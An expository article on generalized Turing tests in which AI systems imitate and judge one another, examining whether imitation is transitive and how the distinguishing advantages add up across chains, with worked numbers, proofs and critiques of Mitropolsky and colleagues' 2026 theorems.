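# Transitivity of imitation and the ordering of AI systems by capability

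## What it means for one AI system to imitate another

Developers usually compare AI systems by giving them the same questions and counting the right answers. These tests become less useful over time because the questions leak into the training data of later systems, and the best systems score too close to full marks for the test to separate them. Another method needs no question set. One system imitates the other, and a judge tries to detect the imitation. If system A can pass as system B, there is some reason to think that A has at least B's abilities. Whether many such results can be combined into a ranking depends largely on whether imitation is transitive, meaning that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C.

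### Turing's game and its human judges

The test descends from a parlour game. The British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), described a man and a woman who answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room. The man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, a machine pretends to be human, a real person answers as themselves, and a human decides which is which. The machine is the imitator, the human it pretends to be is the target, and the person deciding is the judge. (Some papers call the imitator the "actor" and the judge the "distinguisher".)

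Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes. Language models now do much better than he predicted. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then pick the human. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56%. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in only 23%, so they were not simply guessing. When Jones and Bergen extended the conversations to fifteen minutes, judges still picked GPT-5 in 59% of games.

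An AI system can fail at imitation because its instructions lack detail, even if it has the ability. In the same study, GPT-4.5 reached 73% only when the prompt described a character to play: a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. It won 36% when the prompt did little more than tell it to convince the interrogator that it was human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be worse at working out what that requires.

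How hard it is to pass a Turing test depends on the judge's questions. Jones and Bergen found that judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence, and strictly speaking, of how well a program matches the judge's idea of a human.

### Replacing the human with any system

The target in the game does not have to be human. Turing pointed out that a fast enough digital computer with enough storage could mimic any machine that moves between definite states according to a known table, and that an interrogator would be unable to tell the two apart. But a programmer would have to write a new program for each target. With a language model, an experimenter can instead try instructed imitation, which means naming the target and telling the model to behave like it. This takes much less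 work, but it succeeds only if the model already has enough information about the target or can find it.

*The Generalized Turing Test* (2026), by Mitropolsky, Neumarker, Rimoldi, Hong and Poggio, turns this into a definition. It covers any system that exchanges text messages in turns, possibly with some randomness in its replies. The test of A against B runs like this:

1. The experimenter starts a fresh copy of B and makes it the judge.
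2. A fair coin decides the judge's partner. It is either another fresh copy of B, or a fresh copy of A with an instruction to imitate B.
3. The judge questions its partner and outputs 1 for "same as me" or 0 for "different".

Let p(A,B) be the probability that the verdict is correct. Guessing gives one half, so the quantity of interest is the distinguishing advantage:

d(A,B) = p(A,B) − ½

The experimenter also fixes a tolerance ε, the largest advantage at which A still counts as passing. A ≥ B, read "A passes as B", means d(A,B) ≤ ε. The strict relation A > B means that A passes as B but B does not pass as A. The judge is B itself unless otherwise stated.

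Suppose, with invented numbers, that B accepts fresh copies of itself 90 times in 100 and accepts A's imitation 80 times in 100. In half the games B's partner is a real copy, and B is right 90% of the time. In the other half the partner is A, and B is right 20% of the time. So p(A,B) = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, and d(A,B) = 0.05. A therefore passes as B with a tolerance of 0.05 but not with a tolerance of 0.01. The advantage is always half the difference between the two acceptance rates, here ½ × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.05.

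No theory determines the right value of ε. Turing's 70 per cent would correspond to a tolerance of 0.20, which is very lenient. Mitropolsky (2026), who first set out the definition in the blog post *What is Intelligence?*, admits to not knowing the right constant and suggests that it might depend on how many rounds of conversation the judge gets.

The shortcut also shows how a low advantage can mislead. A judge that answers "same" to everybody accepts its own copies and all imitators at the same rate, so d is zero and every system passes. A zero can therefore mean either a perfect imitation or a useless judge. The advantage falls below zero when the judge accepts the imitator more often than the real thing. This happened with GPT-4.5, where the human judges were right in 27% of games, an advantage of −0.23. GPT-4.5 easily passes under the definition, but it was not behaving just like the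 people it competed with, and anyone who knew of the pattern could have beaten chance by reversing the verdicts. Jones and Bergen concede that one could call this a failure of indistinguishability, but they answer that real people also differ in how human they seem.

### Why passing should count as capability

A ≥ B can be read as "A is at least as capable as B" on the grounds that A can produce any behaviour B can, at least as far as B can tell. Mitropolsky supports this reading with an analogy from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator is a program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from truly random numbers, so its output is as good as random for any efficient use. By the same logic, a system that nobody can distinguish from B should be as good as B.

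The analogy is limited because the cryptographic guarantee covers every efficient test, while A ≥ B covers only the questions that B, the sole judge, happens to ask. If B never asks about chemistry, a pass is poor evidence of A's ability in chemistry.

Failure is even harder to interpret. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise fail to imitate a man because it thinks very differently. He granted that this objection was very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play the game well. His reply applies only when the imitation succeeds. The strict relation A > B also depends on a failure, since it counts B's inability to imitate A as evidence that B is less capable. But B may have failed only because it had the wrong style or lacked some fact about A.

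### From pairs to an order

To rank systems by who can pass as whom, the relation ≥ has to behave like an order. Mathematicians ask for certain properties.

A relation is reflexive if everything stands in that relation to itself. For example, "at least as tall as" is reflexive, but "taller than" is not. Imitation is reflexive if any system B passes as B when told to imitate itself. B could fail by overacting, because in Mitropolsky's set-up the imitator reads an instruction to pretend as well as the judge's first message, while the genuine copy receives only the message. If the instruction doesn't change B's behaviour, d(B,B) is exactly zero.

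A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. For example, if Ann is at least as tall as Ben, and Ben is at least as tall as Carl, then Ann is at least as tall as Carl. Winning at rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. Being within a centimetre of the same height isn't either, because people in a row can each be within a centimetre of their neighbour while the two ends differ by half a metre. Imitation with a tolerance is somewhat similar, because each step in which one system passes as the next may add a little error. The useful form of transitivity therefore often lets the tolerance grow, so that if A passes as B and B passes as C, then A passes as C with a larger ε than either step had.

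A partial order is a relation that is reflexive and transitive and never holds in both directions between two different things. Imitation breaks the last condition whenever two distinct systems can each pass as the other. The usual remedy is to group such systems into classes and order the classes. A partial order can also leave some pairs unranked. If A and B each open by asking for a phrase that only its own copies can give, neither passes as the other, so neither ranks higher. The definition therefore does not guarantee a total ordering, although Mitropolsky had written that any two systems are always comparable, so that transitivity would give one. *The Generalized Turing Test* states only a partial order on classes.

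Only transitivity is hard to establish among these properties. The intuitive argument for it is that if A passes as B, then A can do whatever B can do, so if B can imitate C, A can too.

*The Generalized Turing Test* lists gaps in the argument that imitation is transitive. The argument shows that A can act as B acting as C, but not that A can act as C when told to do so directly. It also requires A to reproduce only B's version of C, including any flaws. Finally, B judges A's imitation of B, but C judges the final imitation and may ask better questions than B did.

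The change of judges is enough to break the argument for systems in general. Suppose B imitates C well enough to pass as C, but when judging, B answers "same" every time. Every system then passes as B, including a program that replies "hello" to every message. That program does not pass as C if C is even a minimally competent judge. Transitivity can therefore hold only under further conditions, and the 2026 paper proves a version of it under several.

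### Where the idea came from

One forerunner of the 2026 work came close to its central question in 2012. *Turing Machines and Recursive Turing Tests*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, defined an imitation game for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. A target program is drawn at random from some distribution, another program tries to imitate it, and a judge scores how similar the two are. In the paper's worked example, the questions are random strings of zeros and ones. The target and the imitator both answer, the imitator then sees the target's answer, and the judge counts how often the answers agree. The game tests learning, because the imitator starts with no knowledge of the target and can use only the target's behaviour. In the 2026 game, the imitator is told the target's name and has to rely on what it already knows about the target.

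Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed their "recursive" test to avoid using humans as the yardstick. It starts with a population of programs, each of which plays imitation games against targets from that population. High scorers get more weight, the next round's targets are drawn from the reweighted population, and the process repeats. The word "recursive" refers to these rounds, not to one system imitating another that imitates a third. The researchers noted that nobody could compute this in general, and suggested ratings like those of chess players as a practical substitute. They were sceptical about the order behind such ratings, seeing "no reason to think that the relations are transitive". A low-rated program might even imitate a high-rated one better than the high-rated one imitates it.

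*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, a companion paper by the same four authors from that year, lets programs fill all the roles, including the judge's, and explicitly makes transitivity a condition for building a scale. It gives a counterexample with three simple programs, in which the second beats the first and the first beats the third, but the second and third tie. The programs play matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. This game tests prediction and evasion and involves no judge or pretence, so the counterexample leaves open whether imitation itself is transitive. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also warned that the difficulty of imitating a program does not correspond to its intelligence, since some unintelligent programs may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones. They concluded that average results over many opponents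 make a more meaningful scale than a strict order.

Others changed the judge and kept the human target. In *The Meta-Turing Test*, Walsh (2017) had humans and machines judge one another. A machine passes if people consistently take it for human and it can pick out the machines that people recognise as machines. Walsh also described a 1996 proposal by Watt in which only machines judge. In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) tabulated nine variants by judge, imitator and target. Only one of them, matching pennies, left humans out altogether. Hernández-Orallo argued that machines should replace humans as both judges and targets.

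Mitropolsky's post appeared on 30 March 2026 on the website of Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. In it, Mitropolsky traced the idea to a conversation with the computer scientist Santosh Vempala about how to tell which of two AI models is more intelligent. He called transitivity "tricky to prove" and sketched an argument for a special class of systems in a modified test. The paper with Neumarker, Rimoldi, Hong and Poggio followed in May, with a fuller theorem and trials on nine language models. It was first subtitled "A Foundation for Comparing Intelligence" and has since been renamed "Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents". The current version is more cautious, acknowledging that the test may not measure any single quantity such as general intelligence.

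That version still presents a Turing test between arbitrary interactive systems as "an idea that has never been considered before", which is too strong. The 2012 papers, which *The Generalized Turing Test* does not cite, already used programs as imitator, target and judge, proposed rating programs from games between pairs, and raised the problem of transitivity. They did not include the instruction to imitate a named system or the rule that the target judges its own imitators. They also set no tolerance, ran no trials, and gave no conditions under which A would pass as C if A passed as B and B passed as C.

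## Adding up the errors when one judge tests every system

Transitivity is easiest to study when one judge tests every system in the same way. The judge is then the same at every link of a chain, where a link is one system passing as its neighbour. The remaining problem is how the errors add up.

### Four systems and one list of questions

Suppose a judge J asks four systems, A, B, C and D, a fixed list of questions and accepts a system if its answers look like D's. For simplicity, each system answers the same way whether it is the imitator or the target. The acceptance rates here are invented.

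| System | Acceptance rate | Advantage when it imitates the next system | Advantage when it imitates D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.95 | – | – |

When A imitates B, the advantage is ½ × (0.79 − 0.71) = 0.04, and it is the same for the other two links, so every link passes at a tolerance of 0.05. But when A imitates D, the advantage is ½ × (0.95 − 0.71) = 0.12, so A fails. B also fails when it imitates D, only two links away, because the advantage is 0.08.

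The three small advantages sum exactly to the large one, because the rates for B and C are each added once and subtracted once. So transitivity holds here only if the tolerance is allowed to grow with the number of links. If we know only that each of k links passed at tolerance ε, we can guarantee only that the end-to-end advantage is at most kε. To guarantee at most 0.05 over three links, each link needs a tolerance of about 0.017. At 0.05 per link, the bound for ten links is 0.5, which tells us nothing because no judge can have an advantage above 0.5.

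The same problem is well known in the study of preferences. Theorists had generally assumed that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people cannot perceive very small differences in what they like. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, repeats Luce's example of 401 cups of coffee. The first cup contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. A person who prefers one cube to five is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but not between the first and the last.

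Luce called this kind of order a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved a theorem, which Suzuki also states, that the items in any finite semiorder can be given scores so that x ranks above y exactly when x's score is higher by more than a fixed threshold. In the example with judge J, the score is the acceptance rate and the threshold is 0.10, twice the tolerance. D ranks above A and B, C ranks above A, and neighbours tie. "Ranks above" is transitive even though "ties with" is not, so J's results give a usable order, but only of how closely the systems resemble D on these questions.

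Semiorders also give a rule for checking a table of passes and fails. If W ranks above X, and Y ranks above Z, then either W ranks above Z or Y ranks above X. Otherwise the combined scores of W and Y would exceed those of X and Z by at most two thresholds, but the two given rankings imply a larger gap. If results break this rule by more than sampling error, no single score with a fixed threshold can explain them.

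### A distance that covers every judge

Acceptance rates describe how one judge responded to a set of conversations. A stronger result would limit what any judge could do with the same conversations, and proving it requires comparing the conversations directly.

Let P and Q be the probability distributions of the transcripts that two systems produce under the same questioning. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025), a paper in learning theory, gives this standard definition along with an equivalent formula:

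TV(P,Q) = max over events E of |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible transcripts x, and without the factor ½ it is called the L1 distance. Suppose one system gives the three possible answers to a single question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other gives them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The L1 distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.1. This is the difference between the two systems' probabilities of giving the first answer, 0.5 and 0.4, and no event has a larger difference.

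Total variation (TV) limits how well a judge can tell P from Q. If a fair coin decides which of the two a transcript comes from, no judge can guess the source correctly with probability above (1 + TV)/2, a standard fact that *Tight Bounds for Sublinear Metric Steiner Tree* (2026) uses in a problem about graphs. The distinguishing advantage is therefore at most TV/2. A judge that always names the likelier source reaches this limit. In the example, an L1 distance of 0.2 means a total variation of 0.1 and an advantage of at most 0.05.

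These factors of two often cause mistakes. Cryptographers usually define "advantage" as the whole difference between the acceptance rates, as *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* does, so their number is twice the one used here.

A judge cannot make two systems easier to tell apart by processing their transcripts further, whether that means summarising them, scoring them or passing them to a panel. *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection* (2019) lists this fact, known as data processing, among the basic properties of total variation.

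The proof that total variation distances add takes two lines. For three distributions P, Q and R and any transcript x,

|P(x) − R(x)| ≤ |P(x) − Q(x)| + |Q(x) − R(x)|

Summing over all x and halving gives

TV(P,R) ≤ TV(P,Q) + TV(Q,R)

This is the triangle inequality, so named because one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. The list of questions need not be fixed, as long as the judge follows the same procedure with every system. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* also states the inequality for a judge that interacts with a system and can choose each question based on earlier answers.

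### The hybrid argument

Cryptographers use the triangle inequality in hybrid arguments. To compare two objects that are hard to compare directly, they construct a series of intermediate objects, called hybrids, each only slightly different from the next.

The blog post *hybrid argument* (2016) gives a typical case, showing that the outputs of n pseudorandom generators still look random when joined end to end. The proof uses a sequence of hybrids, where hybrid i takes its first i blocks from the generators and the rest from a truly random source. Hybrid 0 is truly random, hybrid n is the joined output, and neighbouring hybrids differ in a single block. If no efficient judge can tell neighbouring hybrids apart with an advantage above δ, none can tell hybrid 0 from hybrid n with an advantage above nδ.

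Conversely, if a judge has advantage a between the two ends of a chain of n links, it must have an advantage of at least a/n between some pair of neighbours. A failed end-to-end test therefore sets a lower bound on the worst link. For example, if the judge's advantage is 0.12 across three links, its advantage on at least one of them is 0.04 or more.

The triangle inequality also holds when the judge has limited computing power, as *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) notes. Long chains do little harm in cryptography because the errors there are usually negligible, meaning they shrink faster than one over any polynomial as a size parameter, such as key length, increases. A polynomial number of such errors still adds up to a negligible total. Imitation tests normally have a constant tolerance instead, so the number of links matters much more.

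Each hybrid appears in two comparisons, one with the neighbour before it and one with the neighbour after. The errors add only if the hybrid is the same object in both. Cryptographers meet this condition automatically because they define the hybrids themselves. In a chain of imitations, though, the system in the middle is first a target and then an imitator, and it may behave differently in the two roles.

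### Where the proof for statistical imitation falls short

This difficulty affects the simplest transitivity result in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines a strong kind of imitation that does not depend on a judge. A "statistically imitates" B with error ε if, for any probability distribution over contexts (the text a system has before it when it replies), A's next output when instructed to act as B has an L1 distance of at most ε from B's next output.

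"Any distribution" includes one that puts all its weight on a single context, so A must be close to B in every context, even one that no judge would create. Mitropolsky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this properly, because there are infinitely many contexts. The definition is supposed to make the mathematics simple. Under their Proposition 1, if A statistically imitates B with error ε₁, and B statistically imitates C with error ε₂, then A statistically imitates C with error ε₁ + ε₂. They present this as holding "without any additional assumptions".

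Their proof applies the triangle inequality to each context y and each possible next output x:

|A(x|y) − C(x|y)| ≤ |A(x|y) − B(x|y)| + |B(x|y) − C(x|y)|

The proof then sums over outputs and averages over contexts. The algebra is correct, but the letters change meaning. B behaves as itself when it is the target A imitates, but is instructed to act as C when it imitates C. The proof uses B for both of these distributions. A has the same problem, since it stands for A acting as B on the right and A acting as C on the left.

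A counterexample shows that the gap is real and that Proposition 1, read literally, is false. Suppose a programmer builds A so that the opening instruction "act as B" makes it run an exact copy of B, while "act as C" makes it answer "hello" to everything. Suppose also that B runs an exact copy of C when told to act as C. Then A imitates B perfectly and B imitates C perfectly, but when A is told directly to act as C, it only says "hello". If C never says "hello", the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible value.

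Most of the proof still works if we treat the instruction "act as C" as part of the context. We write c for that instruction and y for the conversation after it.

1. A acting as B must be close to B in every context, including those that begin with c. So A-as-B, given c and then y, is within ε₁ of B given c and then y.
2. B given c and then y is simply B acting as C. It is within ε₂ of C given y.

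The middle object is now the same in both steps, so the errors add to ε₁ + ε₂. But this result concerns A-as-B-as-C, in which A acts as B and, while doing so, follows an instruction to act as C. To extend it to A-as-C, we must also assume that A behaves almost the same when it gets the instruction to act as C directly. If the L1 distance between the two behaviours is at most η in every context, the total error is ε₁ + ε₂ + η. In the counterexample, η is 2.

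Mitropolsky and colleagues make an assumption of this kind in their later theorems. They suggest it would hold if A ignored the earlier instruction to act as B. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do this under nested instructions.

The repair also depends on how the instruction reaches the system. In their trials, Mitropolsky and colleagues gave the models all role instructions as ordinary user messages, so a judge could send the same "act as C" instruction in the middle of a conversation. Many developers put such instructions in a separate system message, which may affect a model more strongly. Then B instructed by a system message to act as C and B instructed by a user to do so may be different imitators, and the experimenter would have to show that they are close.

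A weaker condition than closeness in every context is enough: A passes as B before a class of judges that includes judges that begin by sending "act as C". *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* gives the relevant argument. If a judge can tell two systems apart when each is placed inside the same larger system, then another judge can tell the bare systems apart by running the larger system itself. Sending "act as C" before the conversation starts is a very simple larger system. If there is only one judge, it might never send that instruction.

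### From one message to a whole conversation

Statistical imitation has another practical limit. In the proof of Proposition 1, x is the system's next output, so the error is per message. But a judge sees the whole conversation and can collect evidence from every reply.

The hybrid argument shows how the errors add up. It uses a series of conversations in which the imitator writes the first i replies and the target writes the rest. Increasing i by one changes the author of only one reply. *Hybrid argument* describes the same construction in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's example. There the learner takes the first i steps and the expert takes the rest.

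If the L1 error is 0.01 per message, each message adds at most 0.005 to the total variation distance. Over 20 messages the distance is at most 0.1, which allows an advantage of up to 0.05. So an imitation that is very accurate on each message can still reach a tolerance of 0.05 in a single conversation.

The limit is nearly exact. Suppose the imitator copies the target perfectly, except that each message has a 1 in 200 chance of containing a slip the target never makes. The L1 error is 0.01 per message. The chance of at least one slip in 20 messages is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 0.095. A judge that rejects its partner if it sees a slip and accepts otherwise gets an advantage of about 0.048. Perfect replies after a slip do not help the imitator, because the judge has already seen the slip. In imitation learning, by contrast, the expert can often recover from the learner's mistake, and the argument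 in the blog post relies on that.

The errors from links and messages multiply. If a chain has k links, a conversation has n replies, and the L1 error is at most e per message on each link, then

advantage ≤ k × n × e / 4

For three links and 20 replies, keeping the advantage to at most 0.05 requires an error of about 0.0033 or less per message. This formula applies to nested imitation, so any difference between nested and direct instructions must be added as another link.

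The sum requires the imitator to be close to its target only on average over the conversations that the judge has with the real target, not in every possible context. *Testing Graph Clusterability* (2018), a paper on algorithms for large networks, proves a lemma that gives this result when applied reply by reply. The lemma states that the distance between two pairs of random variables is at most the distance between their first parts, plus the average distance between their second parts given the same first part, where the average is over first parts produced by one of the two sources. The judge's questions add nothing to the sum, because the same judge asks the same questions after the same history. An experimenter could therefore collect real conversations between the judge and the target and study the imitator's next replies there.

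### One judge with several targets

In the opening example, J always asked whether a system looked like D. In a real chain, J tests for B in one link and for C in another, and may ask different questions each time, so keeping the same judge is not enough. Suppose J asks only about poetry when testing for B and only about chemistry when testing for C. A writes poems just like B's but knows no chemistry, while B answers chemistry questions just like C. J has zero advantage on both links, yet easily detects A's imitation of C.

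Mitropolsky and colleagues deal with this in their Theorem 6 by assuming that the judge's tests overlap. The theorem says that if A passes as B at tolerance α and B passes as C at tolerance β, both before judge J, then A passes as C before J at tolerance

ε = ½(1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β

Here ζ (zeta) is the smallest probability that J, when testing for B, runs its test for C instead. In that case J instructs its partner to act as C, asks the questions it would ask to detect C, and gives the verdict it would give in that test. The theorem also allows the reverse, in which J uses its test for B when testing for C, but the printed proof covers only the first case. The proof assumes that J is at least as likely to reject A-as-B-as-C as to reject A-as-C, which is a version of the assumption needed to repair Proposition 1.

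The formula follows from the acceptance rates. When J carries out its test for C during a test for B, its partner is either B acting as C or A acting as B acting as C. J is right if it accepts B and rejects A. Treating the nested A as A-as-C, J's chance of being right is

½ + d(A,C) − d(B,C)

where both advantages are those of J. This happens with probability at least ζ. The proof ignores all other cases, in effect counting J as wrong in every one of them. J's overall chance of success in the test for B is therefore at least ζ × (½ + d(A,C) − d(B,C)). Since A passes as B, that chance is also at most ½ + α. Putting the two together, and using the fact that d(B,C) is at most β, gives the theorem.

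With ζ = 1, J always runs the same test and the formula becomes α + β, the simple sum from the opening example. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the case of ζ above 0.99, where the extra error is about 0.01. The extra error grows quickly as ζ falls. At ζ = 0.5, the first term alone is ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5. No advantage can exceed 0.5, so the theorem rules out nothing, even if both links are perfect.

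Most of this loss comes from counting J as wrong in all the other cases, which is an extreme thing to allow for. Suppose instead that J does at least as well as guessing whenever it does not run its test for C. Its success in the test for B is then at least ½ + ζ × (d(A,C) − d(B,C)), and the bound improves to

ε = α/ζ + β

Mitropolsky and colleagues make the same assumption for their main transitivity theorem, where each system judges its own imitators, but not here. The difference is large, as the figures for α = β = 0.05 show.

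| ζ | Tolerance in Theorem 6 | Tolerance if J otherwise does at least as well as guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 0.161 | 0.106 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 (empty) | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 (empty) | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 5.05 (empty) | 0.55 (empty) |

The assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed. In Jones and Bergen's study, for example, the human judges had an advantage of −0.23 against GPT-4.5. If J's success in the other cases can fall as much as κ below one half, the bound becomes α/ζ + β + κ(1/ζ − 1). Setting κ to ½ gives Theorem 6, and setting it to 0 gives the improved version. With κ = 0.23, as in the human games, and ζ = 0.9, the κ term adds only about 0.026 to the bound.

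Even the improved bound divides α by ζ, which magnifies any uncertainty in the measurement. According to Mitropolsky and colleagues, the standard error of a measured advantage can be as large as ¼√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests with the real target and with the imitator. With 25 tests of each kind, that is about 0.07. Dividing by ζ = 0.5 doubles this to 0.14, nearly as large as the tolerance in that row of the table.

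J's decision to run the test for C must also not depend on who the partner is. If J switched to that test only after a suspicious reply, the partner would more often be A in those cases, and the calculation's assumption of a fair coin would fail. J can avoid this by choosing its test at random before the conversation starts.

An ordinary language model is unlikely to meet the condition on ζ without help. In the fixed-judge trials of Mitropolsky and colleagues, the prompt names one target and instructs the judge to find out whether its partner is that model, with no suggestion that the judge tell the partner to imitate a third system. An experimenter who controls the judge can set ζ to 1 by making J send "act as C" at the start of every test for B. But α then measures how well A imitates B's imitation of C, which is little evidence of how well A imitates B in general. An experimenter who has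 J's test for C could also run it directly on A. The theorem is therefore most useful to someone who has the results for the two links but cannot run the direct test.

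## Proving transitivity when each system judges its own imitators

When one judge tests every system, the errors add because each system in the middle of a chain has a single acceptance rate, which cancels out of the sum. This fails when each system judges its own imitators, because B then judges A's imitation and C judges B's. Suppose B accepts 90% of its own copies and 90% of A's imitations of B, and C accepts 95% of its own copies and 95% of B's imitations of C. Both advantages are zero, but these rates don't limit how often C accepts A's imitations of C. If C accepts only 5% of them, its advantage is ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, close to the maximum of 0.5.

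This can happen even if B and C are both good judges, because A only has to handle the questions B asks, and B may never ask for an imitation of C. Theorem 3 of *The Generalized Turing Test*, the paper's main result on transitivity, addresses this by assuming that B sometimes asks for one.

### Recursive judges

A recursive judge sometimes tests its partner by telling it to imitate a third system. B is a recursive judge for C with probability ζ if, in at least that share of the games it judges, B does the following:

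1. It sends its partner the message that would open a test against C, which tells the partner to act as C.
2. From then on, it behaves as it would if it had itself received instructions to act as C and to judge whether its partner is C.

B then has two roles at once, since it pretends to be C while C judges. Its partner becomes B-as-C if it was a genuine copy of B, and A-as-B-as-C if it was A pretending to be B.

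A judge that sends the message but then continues with its own questions does not qualify. Mitropolsky and colleagues note that the two steps could have separate probabilities, in which case ζ is their product. If B sends the message in half its games and then judges as C in a fifth of those, ζ is 0.1.

Cryptographers avoid the problem of changing judges by allowing almost any judge. Maurer (2012) proves in *Constructive Cryptography* that if one protocol turns a resource R into S with error ε, and another turns S into T with error ε′, then together they turn R into T with error ε + ε′. For example, one protocol might make an insecure channel tamper-proof, and the other might add secrecy. The errors add because each error bound holds for every judge in a large class, and a judge that absorbs another component of the system still belongs to that class. In an imitation test, the bound on d(A,B)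 holds for only one judge, B. A recursive B does absorb C's test, but only in a fraction ζ of its games, which is why the theorem divides by ζ.

Maurer also points out that judges can absorb components repeatedly, so a class of feasible judges must allow them to grow, as "polynomial time" does. A fixed message limit doesn't allow this. If B and C may each send twenty messages, B uses one to tell its partner to act as C and has only nineteen left for C's test.

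### What the theorem says

Theorem 3 makes six assumptions:

- A passes as B with tolerance α when B judges.
- B passes as C with tolerance β when C judges.
- B is a recursive judge for C with probability ζ.
- When B acts as C in the role of judge, its outputs are within an L1 distance γ of C's own outputs in that role, for any distribution of contexts.
- When A receives a direct instruction to act as C, it does no worse before C than when it acts as B acting as C, except with probability at most δ.
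- In the games where B does not recurse, it is right at least half the time.

Then A passes as C, with C as the judge, at tolerance

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

The first two terms are the same as for a single judge that sometimes runs its test for C while testing for B and otherwise does at least as well as guessing. Changing the judge adds γ, and the nested instruction adds δ.

Suppose the experimenter wants ε = 0.1. Mitropolsky and colleagues show that it is enough for ζ to be at least ε, for β, γ and δ each to be at most ε/4, and for α to be at most ε²/4. Here, that means B recurses in at least one game in ten, β, γ and δ are each at most 0.025, and α is at most 0.0025. Then α/ζ is also at most 0.025, so β, γ, δ and α/ζ add up to at most 0.1.

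An α of 0.0025 is very strict, because it allows B's acceptance rates for its own copies and for A to differ by at most half a percentage point. To measure the advantage with a standard error of half of α, an experimenter would need 80,000 games of each kind if B accepts about half its partners, or about 15,000 if B accepts about 95% of them. A judge that recurses more often would allow a larger α, which could be 0.0125 with ζ = 0.5.

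No proof can avoid the division by ζ under these assumptions. Suppose B recurses in a tenth of its games. In those games it always identifies its partner correctly, and in the rest it accepts everyone. B is right in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of all games, so A passes as B with a tolerance of 0.05. If B acting as C judges exactly as C does, then C identifies A every time, with an advantage of 0.5, which equals α/ζ = 0.05/0.1.

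### The proof in four replacements

The proof starts from the game in which B judges A and changes one part at a time until it becomes the game in which C judges A. The last column of the table gives the limits for the worked case with ε = 0.1.

| Judge | Partner it should reject | Partner it should accept | Limit on the chance of a correct verdict | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A-as-B | B | ½ + α | 0.5025 |
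| B-as-C | A-as-B-as-C | B-as-C | ½ + α/ζ | 0.525 |
| C | A-as-B-as-C | B-as-C | ½ + α/ζ + γ | 0.550 |
| C | A-as-B-as-C | C | ½ + α/ζ + γ + β | 0.575 |
| C | A-as-C | C | ½ + α/ζ + γ + β + δ | 0.600 |

1. Replace all of B's games with only those in which it recurses. Let P′ be B's chance of being right in these. In the other games B is right at least half the time, so its overall chance is at least (1 − ζ) × ½ + ζP′. Since A passes as B, the overall chance is also at most ½ + α. Rearranging gives P′ ≤ ½ + α/ζ. As with a single judge, B's decision to recurse must not depend on who its partner is.

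2. Replace the judge B-as-C with the real C. C would never meet these two partners in an ordinary test, because one of its partners there is always a genuine C. But a judge is just a procedure for asking questions and giving a verdict, so the proof can apply it to any pair of partners. Because B-as-C judges almost as C does, C's chance of being right is at most γ higher.

3. Replace the genuine partner B-as-C with C. The difference between C's acceptance rates for its own copies and for B-as-C is 2d(B,C), by the definition of the advantage. This partner appears in half the games, so C's chance of being right changes by exactly d(B,C), which is at most β.

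4. Replace A-as-B-as-C with A-as-C. C may reject A more often when A receives the instruction directly, but by at most δ. This partner also appears in only half the games, so the true cost is δ/2. The theorem rounds it up to δ.

Step 4 would hold automatically if A ran B's program, because A would then reproduce everything B does, including B's response to "act as C". Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish imitation from this kind of simulation by a universal Turing machine, which can behave like any other Turing machine when given the right input. A language model that imitates B from B's name isn't guaranteed to respond to "act as C" as B would.

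The two instructions can look different. In the trial prompts of Mitropolsky and colleagues, the instruction to imitate B ends by quoting the judge's first message. If that message is "act as C", A receives it as quoted text inside the instruction to act as B.

### Mistakes in the games without recursion

In step 1, the current version of the proof assumes that B is no worse than chance in the games where it does not recurse. The first version of the paper assumed only that d(A,B), the advantage over all games, was not negative, which is too weak. Suppose B recurses in a tenth of its games and is always right in them, but is right in only 44.4% of the others. Overall it is right half the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 ≈ 0.5. A then passes as B with α = 0, even though C would catch it every time.

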